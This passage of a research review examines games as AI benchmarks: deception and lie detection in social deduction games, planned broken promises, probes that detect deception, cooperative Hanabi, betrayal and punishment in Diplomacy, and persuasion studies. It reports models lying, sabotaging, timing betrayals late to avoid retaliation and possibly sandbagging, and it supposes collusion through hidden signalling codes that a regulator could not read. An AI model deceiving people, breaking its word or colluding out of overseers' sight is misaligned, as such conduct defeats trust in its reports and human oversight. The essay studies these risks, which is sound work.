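Patel chose this game because it was impressive, as Every did with its Diplomacy games. The game shows that the best models can run such a scheme, but not how often they do.

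### Do models lie better than they catch lies?

Several researchers believe that models are improving faster at lying than at detecting lies. If so, a company couldn't rely on one model to supervise an equally advanced one. The table sets out the main evidence from social deduction games. It includes *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026), which compared models with people at Mafia, the game on which Werewolf is based, and *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a game in which players choose whether to be honest.

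| Study | Games | Lying | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and Garriga-Alonso | 2,054 games of Among Us, 18 models | Reasoning models have much higher ratings as impostors | Reasoning models are no better than older ones as crewmates |
| *WOLF* | 100 games of Werewolf | Werewolves won 70 games and villagers 10; 20 had no winner | Players' judgments matched the speakers' own labels 52% of the time |
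| Kao and colleagues | 35 games of Mafia by GPT-4o and 28 by people | GPT-4o was slightly harder to catch than people | A model reading the transcripts named at least one mafia player 52% of the time for GPT-4o and 59% for people |
| Olson and colleagues | More than 1,000 games, 12 models | Models that accuse accurately also tend to sabotage well | Improves together with deception |
| Cui and colleagues | 150 games of Chinese Werewolf, 12 models | Not measured | Five models guessed the speaker's side from one statement 61–70% of the time, against 50% by chance |

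The Among Us ratings are the main evidence that the gap between deception and detection is growing. In a separate set of 400 games between two models, the larger Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and the smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that frontier models are getting better at deceiving but not at detecting deception.

The scoring may exaggerate the difference. The main experiment assigned models to the seven seats at random, so an impostor had one partner while a crewmate had four. A single crewmate therefore had less influence on the result than a single impostor, so detection ratings would bunch together even if models differed as much in detecting lies as in telling them.

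*WOLF* seems to support the same view less strongly than its werewolves' frequent wins suggest. It reports that players were right 71–73% of the time when they flagged a statement as deceptive, but a player flagging statements at random would have done about as well, because speakers had labelled their own statements deceptive in 72% of the judgments that *WOLF* counts. Villagers labelled 71% of their own statements deceptive, close to the werewolves' 76%, apparently because they counted cautious omissions as deception.

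The numbers in *WOLF* also conflict. Its summary reports that werewolves deceive in 31% of their turns, across 7,320 statements, while its results by role cover 324 statements and give the much higher rates above. The study is better evidence that models struggle to agree on what counts as deceptive than that they are bad at spotting lies.

Kao and colleagues offer the only comparison with people. They had GPT-4-Turbo read each transcript up to the end of a given day and name the two mafia players. It named both correctly in 8% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 13% of the human ones. They conclude that language models are better than people at this kind of deception.

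The evidence for this is weak. The difference in finding at least one mafia player is about six percentage points, and its standard error is about seven, even if every transcript is counted as a separate game. The result reversed on the fourth day, though only 17 games lasted that long. The two sets of transcripts also differ greatly in length. GPT-4o's messages averaged 110 words and people's averaged six, and a typical GPT-4o game had nearly 70 times as much text. The human players were paid recruits from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who may not have tried very hard.

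In LieCraft, models that are better at lying also tend to be better at detecting lies, which contradicts the Among Us result. The two skills are only loosely linked, since Claude 3.7 was the best saboteur and Gemini 2.5 Flash the most accurate accuser. Cui and colleagues report that models can guess a speaker's side better than chance from one statement without context. But the models may not be detecting lies, because werewolves also differ from villagers in what they know.

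These studies are good evidence that models miss many lies. The claim that newer models have improved only at lying rests mostly on the Among Us ratings, which cover models released by spring 2025.

### Ability and inclination

The most common objection to these tests is that a model playing a werewolf has been told to deceive, so it may lie very well in that role and still never lie to a customer. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their game measures the capability to deceive, not the willingness to do so. They also acknowledge that models probably know from their training data that deception helps in Among Us.

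Models that recognize a game may behave in ways they wouldn't elsewhere. Olson and colleagues describe this problem using the "magic circle", a term from the study of play for a space in which the rules of a game suspend ordinary social obligations.

Defenders of these games reply that the ability to deceive matters by itself. A model that lies badly is less dangerous, whatever its inclinations, and a developer who knows that a model lies well has a reason not to rely on its account of what it did. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso add that real situations will sometimes reward deception too, so the game is a reasonable stand-in for them. A low score is less informative than a high one, because a model might play badly on purpose.

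The second reply is to design games in which nobody has to lie. At the start of each LieCraft mission, five players secretly choose to be cooperators or defectors. They then play cards from a shared hand, each of which helps or damages the mission. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage if the cooperators don't identify them. Even five honest players have about a 9% chance of playing enough damaging cards for a sabotage through bad luck, so a defector can plausibly deny responsibility. Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that both roles were worth choosing.

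Given this choice, Claude 3.7 cooperated 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Claude was the most successful defector, so a test of ability alone would have ranked the most cooperative model as the most dangerous. Olson and colleagues found a related pattern when they altered open models to stop them refusing harmful requests. The altered Gemma and DeepSeek models defected much more often but were worse at it.

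Olson and colleagues also changed the story while keeping the rules the same. Averaged over the 12 models, players chose to deceive 40% of the time in a fantasy quest and 14% of the time when handling insurance claims. This difference fits the idea of a magic circle, but the rate was 46% in a story about a financial crisis, so a serious setting doesn't always make models more honest.

They conclude that every model they tested was willing to act unethically. That is a harsh description of Claude, which chose to cooperate essentially every time in five of the ten settings. It is also debatable whether choosing a role that the rules offer and reward is unethical.

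### Planned and unplanned broken promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, did without hidden roles altogether. Their study, a best paper at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, put GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 through six classic games from economics. Groups of five played ten rounds, and every round had three stages:

1. Each model wrote a private plan, including the action it intended to take.
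2. The models announced their actions publicly, one after another.
3. Each model chose its real action in private.

A model broke its word if its action differed from its announcement. The researchers counted the breach as planned if the private plan had already named a different action from the announcement and the model then carried out the plan. The share of planned breaches is

$$\frac{\text{broken promises that the private plan had already set out}}{\text{all broken promises}}$$

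In the conditions with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were planned. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its breaches there were planned. It usually planned to do what it announced, then switched after receiving the other players' messages.

Each model's honesty varied from game to game. Claude kept its word in every round of one game and broke it 61.9% of the time in another. Llama broke its word between 10.2% and 98.6% of the time, depending on the game.

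The Diner's Dilemma shows why such rates need careful reading. Five diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive meal and let the others pay for most of it. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. In groups made up of a single model, GPT-5.2 and Llama both broke their word more than 96% of the time. The GPT players announced the cheap meal but ordered the expensive one and earned 2 points each, while the Llama players did the reverse and earned almost 3 each. Counting broken promises would make the two models look equally deceptive, even though Llama broke its promises to the group's benefit.

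When Claude played the same game with copies of itself, it broke its word every time in the first round but only 6% of the time in the second, after it had learned what the others had done. Llama scored poorly when it played with other models because it tended to treat their announcements as true. One Llama player among four Claude players averaged 0.02 points per round, while the Claude players averaged 2.62.

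These results are a better guide to a model's inclination to lie than a Werewolf score, because here the rules never require anyone to lie. But the prompts are not neutral. They include an instruction to maximize the model's own outcome, and they have separate questions for what it plans to do and what it will say, which suggests that the answers might differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a model's written plan may not reflect how it reached its decision.

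The set-up affects how deliberate the deception looks. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026) tested nine models in single-round games and found that when a model broke a promise, its reasoning usually showed no sign that it was aware of deceiving anyone. In a looser simulation about gathering resources, planned deception usually meant keeping quiet, which labels on statements can't capture. A developer measuring a model's inclination to deceive would therefore need several different games, and the results would still mainly show how the model behaves in similar situations.

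### What a leaderboard rewards

Researchers can report a model's deception without praising it, but a public leaderboard ranks one model first. When Kelly announced Werewolf, Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places, and the announcement presented this as an achievement. Critics can fairly question whether companies should compete to have the model that lies best.

Defenders answer that a model can't reach the top by lying alone, since it must also play villagers. Kelly praised the Gemini models for noticing when a player's votes didn't match their public claims, which is a villager's skill. But Kaggle's leaderboard gave each model one overall rating. A model that wins 80% of its games as a werewolf and 40% as a villager would win 60% overall if it played both roles equally often. A model with the reverse record would also win 60%, although a safety researcher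 would much prefer it. Similarly, the 430-point improvement at Clocktower doesn't show how much of the gain came from better lying.

Benchmarks can easily score deception and lie detection separately. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* ranks seven models at Werewolf and gives each an overall score plus separate ratings as a werewolf and as a villager. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso do much the same for Among Us. A leaderboard could go further and rank models only by how well they detect lies, and put deception scores in a safety report instead.

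### Using the games to build lie detectors

Defenders can also point out that games produce many lies that researchers can use to test lie detectors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tried this with a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained the probe on contrasting examples of honesty and dishonesty unrelated to Among Us, then applied it to Phi-4's games.

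The probe scored 0.99 at detecting deception, meaning it would rate a random deceptive example above a random honest one 99% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe's score fell to 0.65 when it had only the players' actions, most of which involved no speech.

A probe like this may be detecting impostors instead of deception, since impostors do nearly all the deceiving in the game, a risk Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. The artificial lies in *Telling FIBS* help to address it. A detector that has only learned to identify the role will misclassify both the honest statements by impostors and the false ones by crewmates in that collection.

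Deception was easier to detect than to prevent. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also tried to make Llama 3.3 lie less by adjusting the internal features that had worked best for detection. Small adjustments didn't change how the impostors played, and larger ones made them hallucinate.

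## Hanabi and the view that labs should pick cooperative games

Researchers who dislike games that reward lying can choose ones that don't. Dafoe and colleagues made the general case for this in 2020, objecting to research "overly focused on domains that are inherently rivalrous". They believe that purely opposed interests are rare, both in life and among possible games. Drivers, trading partners and governments preparing for a pandemic can all gain by working together, even if they disagree about how to share the benefits.

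One of their examples is a driver who needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Someone in the next lane would let the car in if it were certain to move on, but not if it might stay there. Both drivers would benefit if the first could make a believable promise to move on, but there is no way to make one. Two-player zero-sum games never pose this problem, because a deal that helped one player would hurt the other.

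Dafoe and colleagues still see value in the older games, noting that regret minimization, developed for poker, later improved programs for mixed-motive games. They consider pure cooperation too narrow a focus because problems of trust and commitment arise only where interests partly conflict. Hanabi, in which all players share one score, therefore covers only part of what they want researchers to study.

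### What a hint can mean

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a stack in each colour, in order, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or give a hint by pointing out all of another player's cards of one colour or one number. A hint uses up one of eight tokens, and a discard recovers one. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero.

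In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and number of every card they need, so good players give hints that convey more than their literal meaning.

Suppose Ana wants to help Ben, who holds a red 1 that the team needs and a yellow 1 that it doesn't. If she points out his 1s, he can't tell which to play. If she tells him only that one card is red, he can infer that it is a 1 and that he should play it. Ana could have given Cara a useful hint instead, because Cara holds a blue 1 that is ready to play. Ana would be unlikely to use a hint token on Ben's red card unless he could play it too, and the only red card that anyone can play at this point is a 1.

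Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Ana tells Cara that she holds a 2. Cara assumes it is the white 2, which the team needs next, but it is actually the red 2. Ben sees Cara's card and realizes she is about to make a mistake. He concludes that Ana must be counting on him to hold the red 1, so he plays it. Cara then plays her 2 successfully, and the team has played two cards for one hint token. The whole team gains, including Cara, but the hint worked by giving Cara a false belief. To plan the move, Ana had to predict the wrong conclusion Cara would draw, which is an ability that liars also need.

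### Why partners from self-play fail with strangers

Programs that learn Hanabi through self-play also develop conventions, but these are often arbitrary. Bard and colleagues trained the same learning program from scratch many times. In one run, it learned to use colour hints to tell its partner that the fourth card was safe to discard. In another, it used different colours to show which card to play. Either convention works if both partners follow it, but if they follow different ones, a player will discard or play the wrong cards.

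In a cooperative game, two strategies can each work well when both players use the same one but fail when paired with each other. Driving on the left and driving on the right both work, for example, but not when drivers have learned different rules. Chess and poker programs don't have this problem, because in a two-player zero-sum game a player can safely use any equilibrium strategy against any other.

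In the two-player game, the ten best of these programs scored 20 or more with copies of themselves. Their scores fell sharply when Bard and colleagues paired them with each other, and some scored close to zero with every unfamiliar partner. A team loses all its points after three mistakes, which makes the drop look larger, but these programs still could not finish most games together.

The best scores came from hand-written programs using a code borrowed from puzzles about guessing the colour of one's own hat. In a five-player game, the player giving a hint can choose any of four teammates and name either a colour or a number, so there are eight kinds of hint. Each teammate can play or discard any of their four cards, which makes eight actions, numbered 0 to 7. A program called HatBot picks a good action for each teammate, adds up the four numbers and gives the hint that stands for the remainder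 after dividing the sum by 8.

If the actions are 3, 0, 5 and 6, the sum is 14 and the remainder is 6. The teammate who should take action 5 can see the other three hands and work out that their actions add up to 9. Only adding 5 gives a remainder of 6, so that teammate knows to take action 5. The other three work out their own actions the same way. A program using a similar code averaged 24.89 points with five players, while the best learning program averaged 16.80. But the hints are meaningless to anyone who doesn't know the code. As in chess, a program could get an excellent score without the ability that had made the game interesting to researchers, which in Hanabi was working out what a partner means.

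### Human-like partners and language models

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, made it harder to win with a private signalling code. They trained artificial partners on more than 147,000 games between people, then improved them with reinforcement learning that kept their play close to that of people. Other researchers can test a program with these partners but can't download them to train with. The table gives average scores out of 25.

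| Who plays with the human-like partners | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Other human-like partners | 22.76 | 20.86 |
| Off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions | 21.04 | Not tested |
| A program trained by ordinary self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with a description of human conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without one | 5.43 | 14.38 |

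Off-belief learning did almost as well as the human-like partners without using any human games. Self-play programs therefore fail with strangers because of how researchers usually train them, and researchers can correct this without collecting more human data. The evidence is weakened by R1 playing only 100 games in each setting, while the others played 1,000, and by the partners being programs that imitate people. In three-player games, these programs' top-ranked move matched the human player's less than half the time.

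Language models seem to cope better with unfamiliar partners than self-play programs do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models in teams of two to five. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when the prompt listed what each player could deduce from earlier hints. The four strongest scored 1.2 to 3.7 points lower when they had to keep track of this themselves.

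Ramesh and colleagues then put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which had averaged 14.9, into teams of o4-mini, which had averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, whereas separately trained self-play programs would have scored far lower together than with copies of themselves. Language models have all learned from human writing, which probably gives them similar expectations about what a hint means. However, this experiment mixed only one pair of models. All 17 models tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well play better.

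### Melting Pot and Concordia

Hanabi players know that their partners share their goal. DeepMind's Melting Pot, introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), removed that certainty. It has more than 80 test scenarios, most of them with mixed motives. A program can practise in each simulated world without limit, but the test places it there with unfamiliar players. In one world, players earn rewards by picking berries, which stop growing if nobody cleans the river, but each player would rather leave the cleaning to others.

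Leibo and colleagues compared ordinary programs, each trained on its own reward, with "prosocial" versions trained on the group's average reward. In the river world, only the prosocial versions learned to do much better than chance. But across all the scenarios, they did worse than the ordinary ones. Some had met only cooperative partners in training, and defectors exploited them in the tests. Others learned poorly because a shared reward makes it hard to tell whose action earned it.

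Melting Pot's scoring also put prosocial programs at a disadvantage. Its main measure is the average reward of the programs under test, excluding the rewards of the unfamiliar programs they play with. Those other programs usually earned more alongside prosocial ones, but this didn't raise the prosocial programs' scores. A lab that trained only for a high score would have had some reason to prefer selfish programs, even though the benchmark was meant to encourage work on cooperation.

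The Concordia contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference applied the same approach to language models. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The 25 teams all used the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed by writing the code around it, such as code for its memory. Their agents haggled over fruit, negotiated an alliance between villages and decided whether to join a strike. A strike would raise everyone's wages if enough workers joined, but each worker could earn more in the meantime by staying at work.

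The average agent scored 0.43 on a scale from 0, the lowest possible result, to 1, the highest, and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline. Agents did worse in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging bad behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so they may have tuned their code too closely to the practice ones. The contest used only one small model, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

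### Agreements, betrayal and punishment

Diplomacy can also serve as a cooperative benchmark if researchers study agreements as well as victories. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind programs that played without messages a simple way to make deals. In one version, two players could agree on peace for the coming turn, which ruled out moves into each other's territory. In another, they could agree on the exact move of every unit they controlled.

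To choose a deal, an agent simulates the next turn and estimates how much the deal would improve each side's chance of winning. It looks for a deal where the product of the two gains is large, following a rule called the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose one deal adds 6 percentage points to one player's chances and 1 to the other's, and another adds 3 to each. The products are 6 and 9, so the rule favours the equal deal even though its total gain is smaller.

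Kramár and colleagues first made these agreements binding, then let some agents break them. They also built agents that punish a breach. Once a partner has broken a deal, a punishing agent spends the rest of the game maximizing

$$V_{\text{own}} - V_{\text{breaker}}$$

where each $V$ is a player's estimated chance of winning. Such an agent would accept a fall in its own chances from 20% to 17% if this cut the offender's from 25% to 15%.

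| Agent | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Makes deals and keeps them | Agents that can't make deals | Wins up to 2.49 times as often |
| Breaks a deal whenever this looks profitable | Agents that keep deals and ignore breaches | Wins two to three times as often |
| Breaks a deal whenever this looks profitable | A majority of punishing agents | Wins much less often than they do |
| Waits for the best moment to break a deal | Six punishing agents | Wins 1.0–1.7% more often than they do |

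A milder response, refusing all further deals with the offender, also reduced the advantage of breaking agreements, but by less than punishment did.

Betrayal in Diplomacy went from very useful to almost useless when the other players began to punish it, even though the rules stayed the same. A lab that trains a model on a negotiation game therefore has to choose the model's opponents as carefully as the game. Cicero's training gave it little reason to expect retaliation, while an agent that practised against players who punish betrayal would learn to keep nearly all its promises.

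It would not necessarily learn to be honest. The agent that waited for the best moment to break an agreement kept at least 99.7% of its agreements, so it would score almost perfectly on a test that counted broken promises. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on average around turn 82 of 101 in the peace version, when its rivals could do little about it, and it won more than half of those games.

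Punishment is also less stable than it appears in the table. Punishing a partner also hurts the punisher, so agents that keep learning may stop doing it or begin to break agreements themselves. These agents could identify every breach with certainty because each deal specified which moves it allowed. Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to look for broken promises in ordinary language, and only about half of those it flagged were real. Agents that punished on such evidence would often attack partners who had kept their word.

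### Collusion and coercion

Cooperation that benefits its participants sometimes harms everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of bidders who agree to keep an auction price low, and they cite research suggesting that pricing algorithms could collude without exchanging messages. They also concede a risk of coercion, since an agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats.

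Hanabi rewards players for passing information through moves that have an innocent literal meaning, a skill that could also help programs collude. Two pricing programs with a code like HatBot's could coordinate in full view of a regulator. Bard and colleagues did not test whether practice at Hanabi makes this more likely, so it is only a possibility. Tests with human-like partners should reduce the risk, since they reward hints that a person can interpret. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge a different danger, that a model that better understands other people's beliefs could use that understanding to manipulate them. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025), a similar test of language models, warns more generally about "enhanced AI collaboration". Concordia's results make the concern about manipulation more concrete, since its best agents stood out for their skill at persuasion.

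Dafoe and colleagues still expect cooperative skill to do more good than harm if many people have it. They argue that when both sides improve, gains in coercive skill largely cancel out, as they do when two chess players both train, while gains in cooperative skill add up. This argument is reasonable for evenly matched parties, but it offers little reassurance to customers whose suppliers have much better software than they do. Dafoe and colleagues leave open when the harm to outsiders would outweigh the benefits. They suggest favouring skills that help cooperation more than coercion, such as making contracts that need both sides' consent. This would be a form of differential technology development (advancing safer technologies ahead of dangerous ones).

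They also admit that rivalry between groups may be one of the best ways to teach cooperation within each group. If so, labs can't avoid competitive games entirely, even when they want a model to learn cooperation.

### Are the scores as reliable?

A win in a zero-sum game means much the same thing to everyone, an advantage that cooperative games lack. Published scores for DeepSeek-R1 at two-player Hanabi range from about 5 to 14. Dizdarević and colleagues recorded 5.43 with human-like partners. Teams made up only of R1 scored 6 on the SPIN-Bench benchmark, while Ramesh and colleagues measured 14.2 with a simple prompt. Some of the difference comes from the partners and the prompts, and the scoring also differs. When a team made its third mistake, Ramesh and colleagues let it keep the points it had already earned, while Dizdarević and colleagues gave it zero.

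Mixed-motive games add another difficulty, since somebody has to decide what counts as good play. Concordia's designers decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative. They also ranked the entries by several methods, and the same three agents made the top three each time. *Beyond the high score* (2025) reports separate abilities instead of one total for entries in a Melting Pot contest.

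### Have the labs changed direction?

There is little evidence that cooperative benchmarks have redirected the labs. The citation counts by Dafoe and colleagues cover research up to 2020, before their appeal could have had any effect, and even then work on pure conflict drew far less than half of the citations. They also observed that the field already seemed to be turning towards Hanabi and similar games on its own.

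DeepMind has stayed interested in cooperation. Its researchers worked on the Hanabi Challenge, Melting Pot, agreements in Diplomacy, and Concordia, and it helped fund the Concordia contest. But the main Hanabi results of 2025 and 2026 come from universities, and Ramesh and colleagues relied on donated computing time. Google opened its public Game Arena with chess and then added poker and Werewolf, all of which set players or teams against each other. Lists of authors and sponsors don't show how much money or computing power a lab devotes to cooperation, or whether any of this work affects how it trains its main models.

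Language models' results suggest that the Hanabi benchmark had little to do with their progress. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, reasoning models generally scored above 13 and other models below 10. Developers built reasoning models largely for subjects such as mathematics and programming, so these models' better play at Hanabi was probably a by-product.

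## Whether games still decide which skills models acquire

Chess tournaments helped programs that used full-width search replace selective ones, but language models probably improved at Hanabi for reasons that had little to do with the game. It is unclear which case is typical now that so much AI research concerns language models.

A game can influence a model's skills by changing what researchers study, what developers train on or what companies advertise. These influences are easy to confuse but can occur separately. A company might train a model on Diplomacy without ever mentioning it, or publicize a Werewolf ranking without having done anything specific to improve it.

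### What researchers study

The best figures on how benchmarks concentrate research cover datasets rather than games. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues counted how often researchers used each dataset between 2015 and 2020, drawing on Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers. Their main analysis covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as image generation and sentiment analysis.

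They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. With a correction for small samples, the formula is

$$G = \frac{\text{average difference in use between two datasets}}{2 \times \text{average use of a dataset}}$$

If researchers working on one task use five datasets 55, 25, 10, 5 and 5 times, the average is 20 uses per dataset, and pairs of datasets differ by 24 uses on average. The Gini coefficient is that difference divided by twice the average, or 0.6, which was also the median for real tasks in 2020. After allowing for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimate that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. The trend was weaker for language tasks, and its direction depended on how they set up the analysis.

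Researchers also often tested models on datasets built for other tasks. In more than half of the tasks, they did so at least 57.8% of the time. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used a dataset made for image generation. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, Koch suggested that a researcher may know of a more suitable dataset but choose a famous one because reviewers will take the result more seriously.

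Twelve institutions introduced the datasets behind more than half of all recorded uses. Koch and colleagues suggest that this lets a few universities, companies and governments influence which questions researchers ask. In face recognition, for example, companies, the US military or the Chinese government were the only funders of four of the eight leading datasets. Benchmark games also tend to come from a few places, especially DeepMind.

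None of this shows that a popular benchmark draws researchers away from better work. Many researchers may be drawn to a problem for other reasons and then use the benchmark its community already shares. They also need some concentration on shared benchmarks to compare their methods. Koch told AIhub that the study measured the risk of distorted progress, not whether distortion was happening.

### The ideas that didn't survive

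*Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, ICML 2026) tries to explain what harm concentrated evaluation might do. It borrows the idea of exaptation from biology, in which a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another. For instance, bones that once worked the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Research ideas can also find their most important use long after they are proposed, but only if somebody keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this harder, because researchers struggle to attract papers, money and students to an idea that scores poorly today.

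One of their examples is the LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. Researchers then turned to support vector machines, a kind of classifier that did better on the benchmarks of the time. The LSTM attracted little attention for about a decade, and then companies used it to build voice assistants. Neural networks for translation have a similar history, with early versions in the 1990s, but statistical systems dominated the benchmarks until researchers had the data and computers to make neural ones competitive.

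Every idea in these examples eventually succeeded, so they are weak evidence of permanent loss. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the innovations that researchers never pursued. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. This is a good argument for keeping some variety, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much variety AI research has lost or how much of that loss benchmarks caused. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that computing costs and industry structure have also narrowed the field.

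They propose judging papers by several standards at once. A conference could rank submissions separately for novelty and for benchmark performance, then accept the best from each list. This would have helped the chess programmers McCarthy wanted to encourage, who had interesting ideas but whose programs would have lost.

Applying this to games requires some caution, because a single game probably has much less influence on language model researchers than chess had on chess programmers. A chess title was the main prize available to those programmers, while language model researchers can choose from many benchmarks. The clearest recent example of a game's influence is poker, which affected Brown's expectations about test-time compute, but it helped spread an idea that other researchers were already approaching.

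### What developers train on

Games could affect models more directly if developers use them for training. At least one company, Good Start Labs, hopes to make a business of this. It grew out of AI Diplomacy, a project in which Every had language models play one another. According to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025), the company builds game environments to generate reinforcement learning data for frontier labs. Its backers include two venture capital firms, Every, and individual investors from labs such as DeepMind.

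Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, writes that many people asked for the Diplomacy data after the games went online in June 2025. He thinks it is especially useful for work on alignment and deception because the models "lie, cheat, and betray each other to win". But if a developer trains a model on this data and rewards victory, the model will learn to repeat the betrayals that worked. Labeling those betrayals as bad conduct may instead teach the model to avoid them, or teach another model to detect them.

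Good Start's first big partnership was with Bad Cards, an online game in which players complete absurd prompts and a judge picks the funniest answer. Good Start planned to use the judges' choices to rank models by how funny they are and to produce labelled training data. Because the score depends on human taste instead of fixed rules, this is closer to the usual training of chatbots on people's preferences than to self-play at chess.

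Shipper's post is good evidence that investors expect labs to want game data, but weak evidence that labs have bought much of it, since Every owns part of the company and Shipper names no lab as a customer. Shipper also writes that games can generate data to help models with every major task, including coding, but gives no test results to support this.

OpenAI's disclosures point towards a different kind of training. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch post for a model released in September 2026, attributes some of the model's skill at office work to "targeted training for professional environments." On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model also improved greatly at scientific research tasks, so the targeted training can't explain all of its progress. But the post gives outsiders some reason to connect a choice of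 training material with a result, and they have nothing comparable for Diplomacy or Werewolf.

A simulated office can work much like a game. The model gets a situation, takes a series of actions and receives a score at the end. Developers may therefore have kept the training method that games made popular but replaced the games with tasks that customers pay for.

### What companies advertise

IBM once used chess to publicize its computers, and DeepMind became famous for Go. The companies with the highest-ranked models now advertise things other than games. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on its combined index, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

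The table shows how many benchmarks appear in the launch post for GPT-6 Astra (the version before GPT-6.2) and on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. It mostly follows the companies' own headings. OpenAI's loose "professional" group includes web browsing and transcribing sheet music.

| What the benchmark tests | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 6 | 2 |
| Office and other professional work | 7 | 3 |
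| Mathematics | 1 | 0 |
| Science, health and academic knowledge | 7 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 2 |
| Using a computer | 3 | 1 |
| Alignment and safety | 6 | 0 |
| Other | 5 | 3 |
| Board, card or social deduction games | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 14 |

The benchmark most like a game is ARC-AGI-3, which resembles a puzzle video game and places a model in unfamiliar environments divided into levels. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. The test doesn't require a model to bargain, bluff or work out whom to trust.

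The companies took the same approach with their newest models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* introduced GPT-6.2 as "a new standard for professional work." According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), the results OpenAI cited included scores for multistep office tasks, scientific research, programming and legal assignments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) highlighted software migrations, working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

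Google is a partial exception because it publicized its Gemini models' lead at Werewolf, but it too stressed skills that office assistants need.

A company's advertising is only indirect evidence of how it trains its models, but a team that knows which scores will appear in the launch post has a reason to improve them. If public scores still steer development at OpenAI and Anthropic, they probably do so mainly through tests of coding, science and office work.

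### Persuasion without a game

Persuasion is a good test of whether models need games to acquire a social skill. Diplomacy and Concordia both call for it, but *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) showed that developers can also make models more persuasive without any game.

Researchers ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model and then rated their agreement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that averaged nine minutes. The researchers calculated the effect by comparing participants' final opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

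The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. One method trained Llama models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. Another used a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model generated at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

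| Change | Extra persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | Fell by 12.5 points |
| Reward model choosing Llama's replies | 2.32 | Fell by 2.2 points |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 | Fell from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Ten times more computation in initial training | 1.59 | Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same |
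| Llama imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26, no clear effect | Rose by 4.9 points |

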